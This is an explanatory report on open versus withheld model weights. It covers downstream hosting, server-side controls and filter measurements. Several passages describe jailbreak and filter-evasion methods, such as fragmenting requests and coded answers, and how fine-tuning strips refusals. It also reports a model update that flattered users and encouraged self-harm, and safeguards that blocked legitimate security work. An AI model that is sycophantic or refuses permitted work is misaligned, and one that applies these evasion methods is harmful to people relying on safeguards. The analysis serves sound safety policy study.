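# Does Withholding Model Weights Protect Safety When Hosting and Services Are Sold Downstream?

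## The question and the arguments on each side

Training an artificial intelligence model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. A developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download. A developer that publishes them can still earn money by running the model for customers or selling related services, but it competes with every other company that has downloaded the weights. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, prefer that term to "open source" because most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences.

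The choice to release or withhold weights affects safety because many precautions against misuse operate on the computer that runs the model. A company that answers every request on its own machines can screen the request, refuse it, log it and close the customer's account. Once the weights are public, other people can run the model on their own machines, and they may be unable to take the same precautions or have no reason to. The question became practical in 2022. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) recount in *Video Deepfake Abuse* how OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 behind a closed service in April 2022, and how Stability AI published the weights of a rival, Stable Diffusion, that August.

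Governments and companies have not settled on an answer. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them and respond as capabilities grew. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which summarises that finding, lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that favour closed models at the frontier, and Nvidia, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face among those that favour open ones. The division is not strict. OpenAI also has an open-weight family, gpt-oss, and Meta had taken a closed course before it published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, as Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

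### One request, from the user to the server

Suppose a small firm sells an application that answers questions about rental contracts. A tenant pastes in a lease and asks how much notice the landlord must give. The application adds its own instructions to the tenant's text and sends everything to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The firm has no copy of the model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes such firms as renting "intelligence on demand".

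The firm may send the request directly to the model's developer, through an account it holds there. If the developer keeps the weights private, this connection is a closed API. The firm may also use an aggregator, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts through one connection. OpenRouter is the leading aggregator. A host is a company that runs a model on servers it owns or rents and charges for the answers, whether or not it built the model.

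When several hosts offer the same model, OpenRouter has to pick one. According to OpenRouter's *Provider routing*, the default method compares what a good answer would actually cost at each host, how fast the text arrives, how often the host turns requests away for lack of capacity, how often requests fail, and whether the model's calls to outside tools are well formed. It then picks a host at random, favouring those that score well. The listed factors do not include how carefully a host screens for abuse. Customers can add conditions, such as requiring that the host retain no data. Hosts that keep prompts solely to prevent abuse can still meet that condition unless the customer's settings exclude them.

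The chosen host then runs the trained model on the request, a step called inference. It sends back text in small units called tokens and charges per million tokens. OpenRouter passes the answer to the application, which shows it to the tenant. The service layer is whatever companies sell on top of inference. In this example, that means the routing and the lease application. Other firms sell technical support or fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples.

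Nobody along this path sees all of it. The application's owner may know the tenant's name, and OpenRouter knows the application's account. The host reads the request but may have little idea who wrote it. OpenRouter's *User Tracking* explains that an application can attach an identifier for each of its users. Where a host requires a user's identity, OpenRouter sends a hash (a scrambled code) instead of the identifier itself. If the application attaches no identifier, all its users look to the host like one account, and a block provoked by one abusive user can affect all the others. This limits the host's service-side controls, which are safeguards applied by whoever runs the server, such as filters, identity checks and bans. Without identifiers, the host can still filter a tenant's text but cannot ban that tenant alone.

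### How an open model reaches its users

The path above covers nearly everything that happens with a closed model. An open model goes through more steps before any request arrives, which Kamachee and colleagues traced for video generators. A developer puts the weights on a distribution platform, a site such as Hugging Face or Civitai from which people download models. Modifiers train a copy further for a special purpose and upload the result, sometimes as an adapter (or LoRA), a small file of extra weights that specialises the original model. Other modifiers may then rework that version and upload it again. Applications that run on these variants make them available to people with no technical skill, while people with the skill can download a model and run it on their own machines. Kamachee and colleagues regard the developers and the distribution platforms as the critical bottlenecks.

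That account has no separate stage for hosts. It needs one for the largest language models, between the modifier and the application, because few application makers own machines that could hold such a model.

The same company can distribute a model and run it, as Hugging Face does with gpt-oss for those who ask. The company that sells access to a model may also be different from the one that runs it. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article on the Chinese company Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3, distinguishes resellers, which forward requests to someone else's servers and profit from the difference in price, from true hosts, which load the weights onto their own machines. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts K3 itself, had to choose hardware, adapt its software and check the results against Moonshot's benchmarks before it could offer the model. Microsoft's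 cloud customers can use K3 through Fireworks AI, a specialist host, on Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). A regulator who wanted a filter on that traffic would first have to find out whether Microsoft or Fireworks could install it.

### Four arrangements

Between a wholly private model and one that anybody may host there are two intermediate arrangements, and both matter for who can apply controls.

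| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Current example |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights, developer only | The developer | Midjourney v7 |
| Private weights, contracted clouds | The developer and the clouds it has chosen | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Open weights, free hosting | Anyone with the hardware | gpt-oss-120b |
| Open weights, restricted commercial hosting | Anyone with the hardware, though large commercial hosts need an agreement | Kimi K3 |

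Bengio and colleagues classify Midjourney v7, an image generator, as a model that people can use only through a particular application. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues similarly described Google as offering its language models only through its own cloud.

Contracted clouds separate control of the weights from control of the server. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells many developers' models through a service named Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the software that a developer delivers into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or answers. Anthropic still attaches conditions. It has designated Claude Fable 5.1 a "Covered Model", a category that carries extra policies on data retention, safety review and access wherever the model is offered (AWS, 2026). Before using Fable 5.1 on Bedrock, a customer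 must agree that Amazon may keep its prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and have people review them. AWS's *Data retention* explains that the developer makes human review a condition of access, although Amazon passes none of the content on to the developer. Customers can apply for an exemption, and Anthropic manages eligibility. Customers can also use the same family of models through Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic operates itself, as AWS (2026) explained when it announced the earlier Claude Fable 5.

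OpenAI has almost no role in hosting gpt-oss. It publishes the weights under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use, along with a usage policy. It does not serve the models through its own API or in ChatGPT, fine-tune them for customers or give hosts technical support, and it ordinarily receives none of the data that users send. People who find violations can report them to OpenAI on a form. The host decides whether to filter content, keep logs or ban users.

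Kimi K3's weights can also be downloaded, but its licence requires a company that sells models as a service to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its and its affiliates' combined revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. In *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, 吕 (2026) reported in September 2026 that Bedrock had added K3 under a revenue-sharing deal. Bedrock therefore runs both a model it could get only from the developer and one whose weights anyone can download.

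### The argument for withholding

OpenAI made an early version of this argument when it began selling access to GPT-3, its 2020 language model, without publishing the weights. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, few organisations could run such large models, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. The company wrote that release through an API "feels inherently safer" because nobody can adjust access to a published model if harmful uses turn up later. OpenAI quoted the same reasoning in a later comment to the NTIA. The safety part of the argument has the following premises.

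1. The server is where many safety controls sit.
2. Publishing the weights lets other people run the model without those controls.
3. The controls reduce harm.
4. The company that sells access applies them.
5. No equally capable model is freely available.

If all five hold, keeping the weights private prevents some harm that publication would allow.

Listing a model's safeguards partly shows how much of its protection sits on the server. OpenAI's server controls in 2020 included a review of each application before launch, restrictions on end users, filters on outputs, limits on their length, monitoring, and the power to cut a customer off. Trained refusals, by contrast, are in-model safeguards and stay with the weights. It would be useful to measure how much misuse each kind stops in a system that has both, since a long list of server controls proves little if the refusals stop most of the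 misuse.

Few dispute that a downloaded model can run without its developer's filters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk after release as irreversible and the safeguards in published weights as relatively easy to remove. It has not been established how many people would run the model without filters, with what skill and at what cost. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes the date on which weights become public from the date on which a given person can use them. For a model of K3's size, these dates could be far apart.

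Testing whether the controls reduce harm requires comparing the rate of misuse with a filter on and off, and measuring how many banned users return under another name or move to a different service. Single cases can support either side. Irene Solaiman, head of global policy at Hugging Face, points out that one of the attackers who blew up a Cybertruck on 1 January 2025 had worked on his plan with ChatGPT, whose weights are private. In *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman attributes this to the easy interface rather than the model itself. This case does not show how many other plans the same service blocked.

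The safety argument for withholding weights also assumes that the seller applies the controls it has. A seller that bans a customer loses income, and one that filters too eagerly drives honest customers away, a pressure that Solaiman describes for services receiving millions of queries a day. In Commey's formula, the developer's payoff is its profit minus χJ, where J is the total harm over time, with later harm discounted, and χ is the fraction of that harm the developer itself bears. If χ is close to zero, a profit-seeking company gains almost nothing by preventing harm, whoever holds the weights. Bans, audits, moderation spending, the treatment of large customers and any legal liability that raises χ would all be evidence of what sellers really do.

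The last premise concerns marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading open models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks. General benchmarks are only a rough guide to marginal risk, because an open model may match a closed one at finding software flaws but be much worse at another dangerous task.

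The answer may also differ between groups, which is the point of Commey's model. He assumes that, while an AI model stays private, each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, through routes that include theft, a foreign release and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one). If a group succeeds at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Immediate release would therefore add q·e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that date, where q is the AI model's usefulness to the group. Commey's baseline sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders with few resources, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. On those figures, release adds 39% of the AI model's usefulness for the adversaries after one year and 50% for the defenders. For opportunists with no other route,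 λ is near zero, so release adds almost all of the AI model's usefulness.

The rates are assumed, not measured, and Commey is explicit that a longer delay for defenders does not by itself make release the better policy, because opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses may outweigh it. The model does show what to find out: how long each group would take to obtain an adequate substitute, for which task, and how much harm or protection would follow.

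### The argument that release need not end control

The opposing argument starts from the cost of running a large model.

1. Most people who use a large model rent it from a host and do not run it themselves.
2. Contracts, laws and payment companies can reach the hosts.
3. A host under that kind of pressure can apply the controls that the developer would have applied.

So publishing the weights need not end control over how people use the model. This conclusion depends on the third step, which defenders of the position often leave unstated. It is also modest, since release could leave much control in place and still allow more harm than withholding would. A person can therefore consistently accept both arguments. The two sides disagree about quantities, above all how much harmful use would take place on machines where nobody applies controls.

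The claim that most users rent rests mainly on the size of the models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and analysts cited in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) think most companies would struggle to deploy it themselves. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, according to Chen. Solaiman distinguishes available models from accessible ones, and gives the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 as an example of a model that many people could download but not afford to work with. In 2020, OpenAI also gave model size as a reason for selling an API.

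Smaller models are easier to run privately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, which has the same architecture as gpt-oss-120b, is designed to fit on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. Usage figures from marketplaces such as OpenRouter record only requests to hosts, so they don't measure how often people run models privately. The relevant figure is the share of misuse that takes place on rented machines, which could be quite different from the share of use. A person planning something illegal has a reason to avoid a server that keeps logs, and may accept a weaker model to do so.

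Whether anyone can put pressure on the hosts depends on how many there are, where they are registered, which payment companies they need and what their contracts require. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 inference providers on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 of them serving some of the same models. Each new provider is another company for regulators to find and another option for customers refused elsewhere. It would help to know whether abusive customers do switch hosts after a refusal, and whether their new hosts depend on the same banks and card networks. Pressure on distribution platforms raises similar doubts. Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from Hugging Face or GitHub a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated one can find a copy elsewhere.

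Some of the tools a host could use once reached are free. The gpt-oss-safeguard models classify text against a written policy, and any host may run them to filter prompts and answers. Information is harder to get, as the hashed identities on OpenRouter show. A test of this premise would send the same abusive requests to the developer's own service and to several independent hosts of the same model, then compare the first replies and what happens to the accounts afterwards.

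The arrangement between Anthropic and Amazon is some evidence that a developer can have safety review carried out on servers it cannot see into, but the same approach may not work for open weights. Amazon agreed to the review to get a model it could not get any other way. A host of gpt-oss already has its copy, so the only thing OpenAI can still withhold from it is the next release.

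## What a developer can control while the weights stay private

A developer that answers every request on its own servers has nine kinds of control over how people use its model, but only some of them depend on keeping the weights private. The test is whether a company that had downloaded the model could apply the same control to its own customers. If it could, the control needs only the server. Private weights are necessary for controls that work only while nobody else has a copy.

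| Control | What it needs | What changes once others hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Account and identity checks | The server | A rejected customer can apply to another host |
| Rate limits | The server | A customer can add up the allowances of several hosts |
| Input filter | The server | A person with a private copy can run it unfiltered |
| The model's own refusal | Neither, since it is in the weights | Anyone with a copy can try to train it away |
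| Output filter | The server | A person with a private copy can run it unfiltered |
| Logging and review | The server | Each host has only its own logs, and private users keep none |
| Bans | The server | A ban covers one host |
| Later updates | The server for filters, private weights for replacing the model everywhere | Old copies stay in use |
| Withdrawal of the model | Private weights | Old copies stay in use |

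*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists similar controls and argues that a developer loses all of them over any copy that somebody downloads. The developer does lose them, but the company running the copy can still monitor, limit and ban its own customers if it wants to.

### From the account to the withdrawal

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS, and found that all four tie each request to an authenticated account. But having an account doesn't mean the provider has verified the customer's identity. Anthropic collects identity documents and biometric data only in defined circumstances, and a customer moves up OpenAI's usage tiers by spending money, from $5 for the first paid tier to $1,000 for the highest.

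In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Weak identity checks also make filters stricter than necessary. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, send much the same requests as criminals. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block such requests until the company can better limit access to people it can trust.

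Rate limits cap how much an account can send. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its fourth tier allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens. A cap slows down anyone who needs thousands of attempts, for instance to find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). It doesn't stop someone who needs only one good answer, and it does little to slow someone with fifty accounts. Public weights weaken the cap further, because an attacker can develop a jailbreak on a private machine, with no cap or logs, and then use it on a hosted model.

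The input filter checks the prompt before the model answers. Ansari found a different design at each of the four companies. AWS sells a filtering layer that customers configure. Anthropic runs its own filters on its servers. OpenAI offers a free, separate moderation service that customers can call before or after the main request. Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of content, such as harassment, and adds filters for personal information and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that customers cannot switch off. Where the customer sets the threshold or decides whether to call the filter, keeping the weights private does not guarantee that any filtering happens.

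If a prompt gets past the input filter, the model may still refuse it because of its training. An output filter then scores the answer. In some systems it does this while the model is still writing, and it can cut the answer off partway. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's launch announcement, which says that the system can pass a flagged Fable 5 request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user, instead of simply refusing.

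Staff can search logs for misuse that no single request reveals. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, although some customers can exclude their content or opt for no retention. Finding an organised campaign requires comparing many accounts over time, and Anthropic hopes to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human help. A developer that is the only host of its model has all the records in one place, whereas records of an open model's use are spread across dozens of hosts. Anthropic said it had blocked all the malicious activity it identified and shared information with governments and other companies (Associated Press, 2026), but this does not cover any activity it failed to identify.

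Besides logging use, a developer can ban customers. Anthropic's policy allows it to slow down, suspend or close an account. Any host could write the same policy, but a ban by the only seller cuts the customer off from the model, at least until they find another account or someone willing to resell access.

Replacing a filter doesn't change the weights, so any host can do it. After the government's order, Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that it blocks the jailbreak that prompted the order in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block others. Updates can also loosen a filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes changes after launch that let through many more harmless biology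 requests.

Replacing the model itself is harder once copies are in circulation, because a host can replace only the copies on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

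Withdrawal is the only control on the list that clearly requires private weights. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and that the company must disable both models for all its customers. Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. An equivalent order about Kimi K3 would have had to reach every host and would still have missed private copies. But the fast withdrawal also meant that customers lost the models for nearly three weeks over a technique that, in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, had found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic found that other public models could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak.

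### What filters stop and what they cost

Filters are the controls with the most published measurements. They became common on frontier models in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic has described two generations of its filters in detail, but it designed both the filters and the tests, which is a reason for some caution about the figures.

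For the first generation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. They had a language model generate prompts and answers of each kind, and disguised many of them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. They used the results to train two language models as classifiers that score text for harm. One scores the prompt, and the other scores the answer after each token and stops it once the score passes a threshold.

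To test a prototype of its safeguards, Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom about 183 were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. The ten target questions concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over an estimated 4,720 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product.

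A revised version, aimed at chemical weapons, was far less obstructive. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that automatically generated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with only its trained refusals, and 4.4% of the time with classifiers added. Wrongful refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, and the computing needed per request rose by 23.7%. The researchers kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training, so 86% is not the success rate of jailbreaks in general. Also, the thousands of hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not the revised version with the low refusal rate.

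Sharma and colleagues also measured how much of the protection came from the server and how much from the weights by running a random tenth of the prompts from the human test against different combinations of safeguards. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and about 14% on one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. So against determined attackers, trained refusals contributed very little and the filters provided nearly all the protection. The sample doesn't include people who simply ask for something harmful, and refusals may well work better against them.

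Attackers learned to get past the filters by scattering a forbidden request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent without the question beside it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these attacks can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions when asked normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. An attacker who gets past the filters may therefore receive bad instructions, though the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that a better attack could reduce accuracy less.

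Cunningham and colleagues answered this by scoring each answer together with its prompt, in what they call an exchange classifier. It was more robust but needed half as much computing again as the earlier pair of classifiers. To save money they put a cheap check in front of it. In the final design the cheap check is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text. For the token at position t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

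p = σ(W·ψ_t + b)

where ψ_t holds the activations, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The system smooths the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to a full classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores then decides whether to block.

| System | Extra computing (earlier pair = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack prompts | Ordinary traffic refused |
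|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious breach here is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation for a model like Claude Opus 4.

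The evidence for a large drop in compute is convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaches. The earlier pair of classifiers had 13 in 695,000 prompts, and the final system had one in 198,000. At the earlier rate, 198,000 prompts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and if breaches were independent, there would be a roughly 12% chance of seeing one or none. The systems also guarded different models. Anthropic says wrongful refusals fell by 87%, but it is comparing the final rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is about a third.

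Human testing may no longer be the right way to measure how well a filter resists attack. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated attacker it had built and run against three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers, using eight questions for each. The attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 cases, and took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the bounty programme. The company says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. Whether or not the weights are public, an outsider running a similar search against a filter would have to send the attempts through accounts that the server's owner can limit and close.

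Other companies' filters show similar gaps. Google DeepMind also uses probes followed by a larger model, in its case to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of safety papers, notes that known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method Google DeepMind tried. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, found that some companies' defences hold up well while others can be broken quickly and cheaply. A person blocked by one model could therefore switch to a comparable one with weaker defences, so the weakest such service limits how much protection private weights provide.

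An average refusal rate can also hide which users are wrongly refused most often. Filters for weapons questions hardly affect most users, but Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, with a larger margin than in any earlier launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards intervened.

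A developer may also have a filter without running it on everything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026.

None of these filters relies on the weights being secret. A classifier that reads only text can sit in front of any model. A probe needs the activations, so it has to run where the weights are, but every host has the weights on its servers. Cunningham and colleagues use an open-weight model, Google's Gemma 3, to illustrate how much computation a probe needs. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites a report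 by the company Goodfire on training and deploying such monitors for Kimi K3. But someone has to train a new probe for each model, which is easier for a developer with labelled attack data than for a host that has never collected any.

### How much already exists

Ansari's survey lists twenty technical methods for governing a model while it is running. Six monitor use, for example by counting tokens or tracing accounts. Seven verify claims about the model, for example by proving cryptographically which model produced an answer. Seven enforce rules through measures such as filters, rate limits and suspension. Ansari rated fifteen of the twenty as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as needing research and one as speculative. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari.

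"Currently deployable" means only that at least one major provider uses the underlying technology commercially. A control with this rating may still be easy to evade or impossible for a regulator to check. To judge how well the controls hold up, Ansari assessed each of the twenty mechanisms against twelve kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer that runs the model, the user, and the person who fine-tunes it. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a user of low capability, six against one of medium capability and three against one of high capability. Ansari says the readiness ratings hold for users of low to medium capability, but on these numbers that is rather generous for medium capability.

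The ratings also assume a cooperative deployer, one that keeps honest records and applies the filters it claims to apply. Output filtering was adequate against an uncooperative deployer of low capability but inadequate against one of medium capability, because a company running its own servers can switch the filter off. None of the twenty was adequate against a state acting as deployer. This is the central difficulty for open weights, since the developer does not choose the deployer. Ansari's fifteen mechanisms are therefore good evidence that a willing host could control abuse, but not that hosts are willing.

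Ansari found that someone who can fine-tune a model can remove behaviour trained into it, but cannot change a separate moderation system, an account limit or a suspension unless they also control the platform. This matters for closed models too, because some developers sell fine-tuning through their APIs. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private version on them without handing over the weights. *MAIAM* cites an experiment in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's trained protections, and Casper and colleagues refer to several similar demonstrations.

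Unlike with a downloaded copy, the developer can inspect the training examples, test the resulting model, keep its filters running and delete the fine-tuned version if something goes wrong. *MAIAM* therefore treats the attack as detectable and revocable. Detection may be harder than that, since Casper and colleagues note that even harmless training data can bring out harmful behaviour. A developer that sells fine-tuning and relies mainly on trained refusals has given up part of the advantage of private weights.

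### Private weights on other companies' servers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell closed models that other companies developed, and contracts divide the controls between the developer and the cloud.

Customers of Google's cloud, for example, can send images to Anthropic's Claude models. Ansari found that Google runs its own classifier on those images to look for suspected CSAM, separately from Anthropic's filtering. Google did not build Claude and has no right to publish it, but it could add the filter because the images pass through its servers. A host of an open image-reading model could do the same. On AWS, customers can also configure the filtering layer, so the developer, the cloud provider and the customer may each be responsible for part of the screening.

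Cloud providers keep most of the logs. Google keeps abuse-monitoring records for 90 days as standard, and for 60 days under a special safety addendum that covers Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and some uses of recent Opus models. Customers can also record their own requests to partner models in a database they own. On AWS, Amazon may keep and review Fable 5.1 traffic but passes none of the content to Anthropic. An attacker who spread a campaign across Anthropic's own platform and two clouds would leave part of the evidence in each place. Private weights make it possible to have a single set of records, but only if the companies share what they find.

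AWS and Google each use their own identity systems to decide who may call a model. Google's addendum sets out how a customer gives consent for the designated models and how access to them can end. Anthropic cannot read prompts on AWS, so it would ordinarily depend on Amazon's reviewers to find an abusive customer there. Someone banned by one company can try another, and the ban carries over only if the companies compare identities.

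Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI has had less scrutiny of this kind. Ansari left it out of his ratings because he regards it as OpenAI's service inside Microsoft's business controls, such as access permissions, private network connections and customer-managed encryption keys. He did not separately examine who filters requests or closes accounts there.

A cloud provider can apply the same technical controls to any model it runs. Amazon can check accounts, limit request rates and keep logs for Kimi K3 as well as for Fable 5.1, but only Anthropic can make these controls a condition of supplying its model.

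## Which safeguards remain after the weights are released

A developer that publishes its weights gives up control of the server, so it has one chance, before release, to build in any protection it wants to keep. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI with the Chinese developer Z.ai, points out that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back.

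### Why release cannot be undone

Copies of a model's weights keep working even if the original is deleted. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If a developer fixes a fault, the fix reaches only the people who install the new version, and somebody who wants to exploit the fault will keep the old one.

A server's owner can improve its filter after each new jailbreak, but the safeguards built into a published model stay the same while attackers improve their methods. Those safeguards therefore have to withstand techniques that nobody had thought of when the developer tested them.

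The safeguards also have to withstand the most skilled attacker. Tse and colleagues divide the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users who never alter weights to teams with money, computing power and data comparable to a developer's. If even one skilled team strips out the safeguards and uploads the result, ordinary users only have to download it.

A developer can publish a filter with the model, but the filter is a separate program, so whoever deploys the model can leave it out and the model will work just as well. Tse and colleagues still think such filters are worth publishing because they prevent accidents, deter unskilled abusers and give other companies a starting point for their own safety systems.

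Some researchers have looked for ways to make a model unusable without its controls, such as tying it to approved hardware or encrypting it so that only the developer can prepare its inputs. According to Casper and colleagues, current methods of computing on encrypted data can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. A model that runs only with its developer's permission would also not be open-weight in the usual sense.

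### Trained refusals

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge body of text. The developer then trains it further on how to behave, including when to refuse. For this, the developer trains it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing such requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights after this training.

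Fine-tuning can quickly undo safeguards trained into a model. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly, using a small batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report in their review that adversarial fine-tuning consistently undid the best refusal training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, and that the most durable safeguard outside testers had examined lasted several hundred. This is partly because refusals are shallow. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* cites research that traced them largely to the first few words of the answer and to one simple pattern in the model's activations.

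Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident too, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss the change.

Removing refusals has become routine. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report that there are hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals, and that Hugging Face carries thousands of such versions of advanced open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted that users could also remove the safety controls from GLM-5.2, a newer model that Z.ai published in June. Thinking Machines trained the refusals out of its own Inkling models to see what they could then do, and concluded that no developer should count on refusals as a durable safeguard in an open release. The number of altered versions does not measure how many people use them for harm, since some users want a model that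 will write violent fiction or help with security work.

Refusals barely reduce a model's general ability, but they obstruct legitimate users. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after guardrails kept leading American models from helping. Removing refusals also barely reduces ability, so an attacker ends up with a model about as capable as the original. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous ability between a model with refusals and one with them removed widens as models grow.

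### Unlearning and training against tampering

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model. Circuit breaking, one of the more effective methods, trains the model on both harmless and hazardous text. The training keeps the model's activations on harmless text as they were and pushes those on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction, which scrambles the model's processing of the hazardous subject. The model loses little general ability.

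Unlearning often hides knowledge rather than removing it. Tse and colleagues report that researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject. Even if unlearning worked perfectly, a user could supply the missing facts in a prompt.

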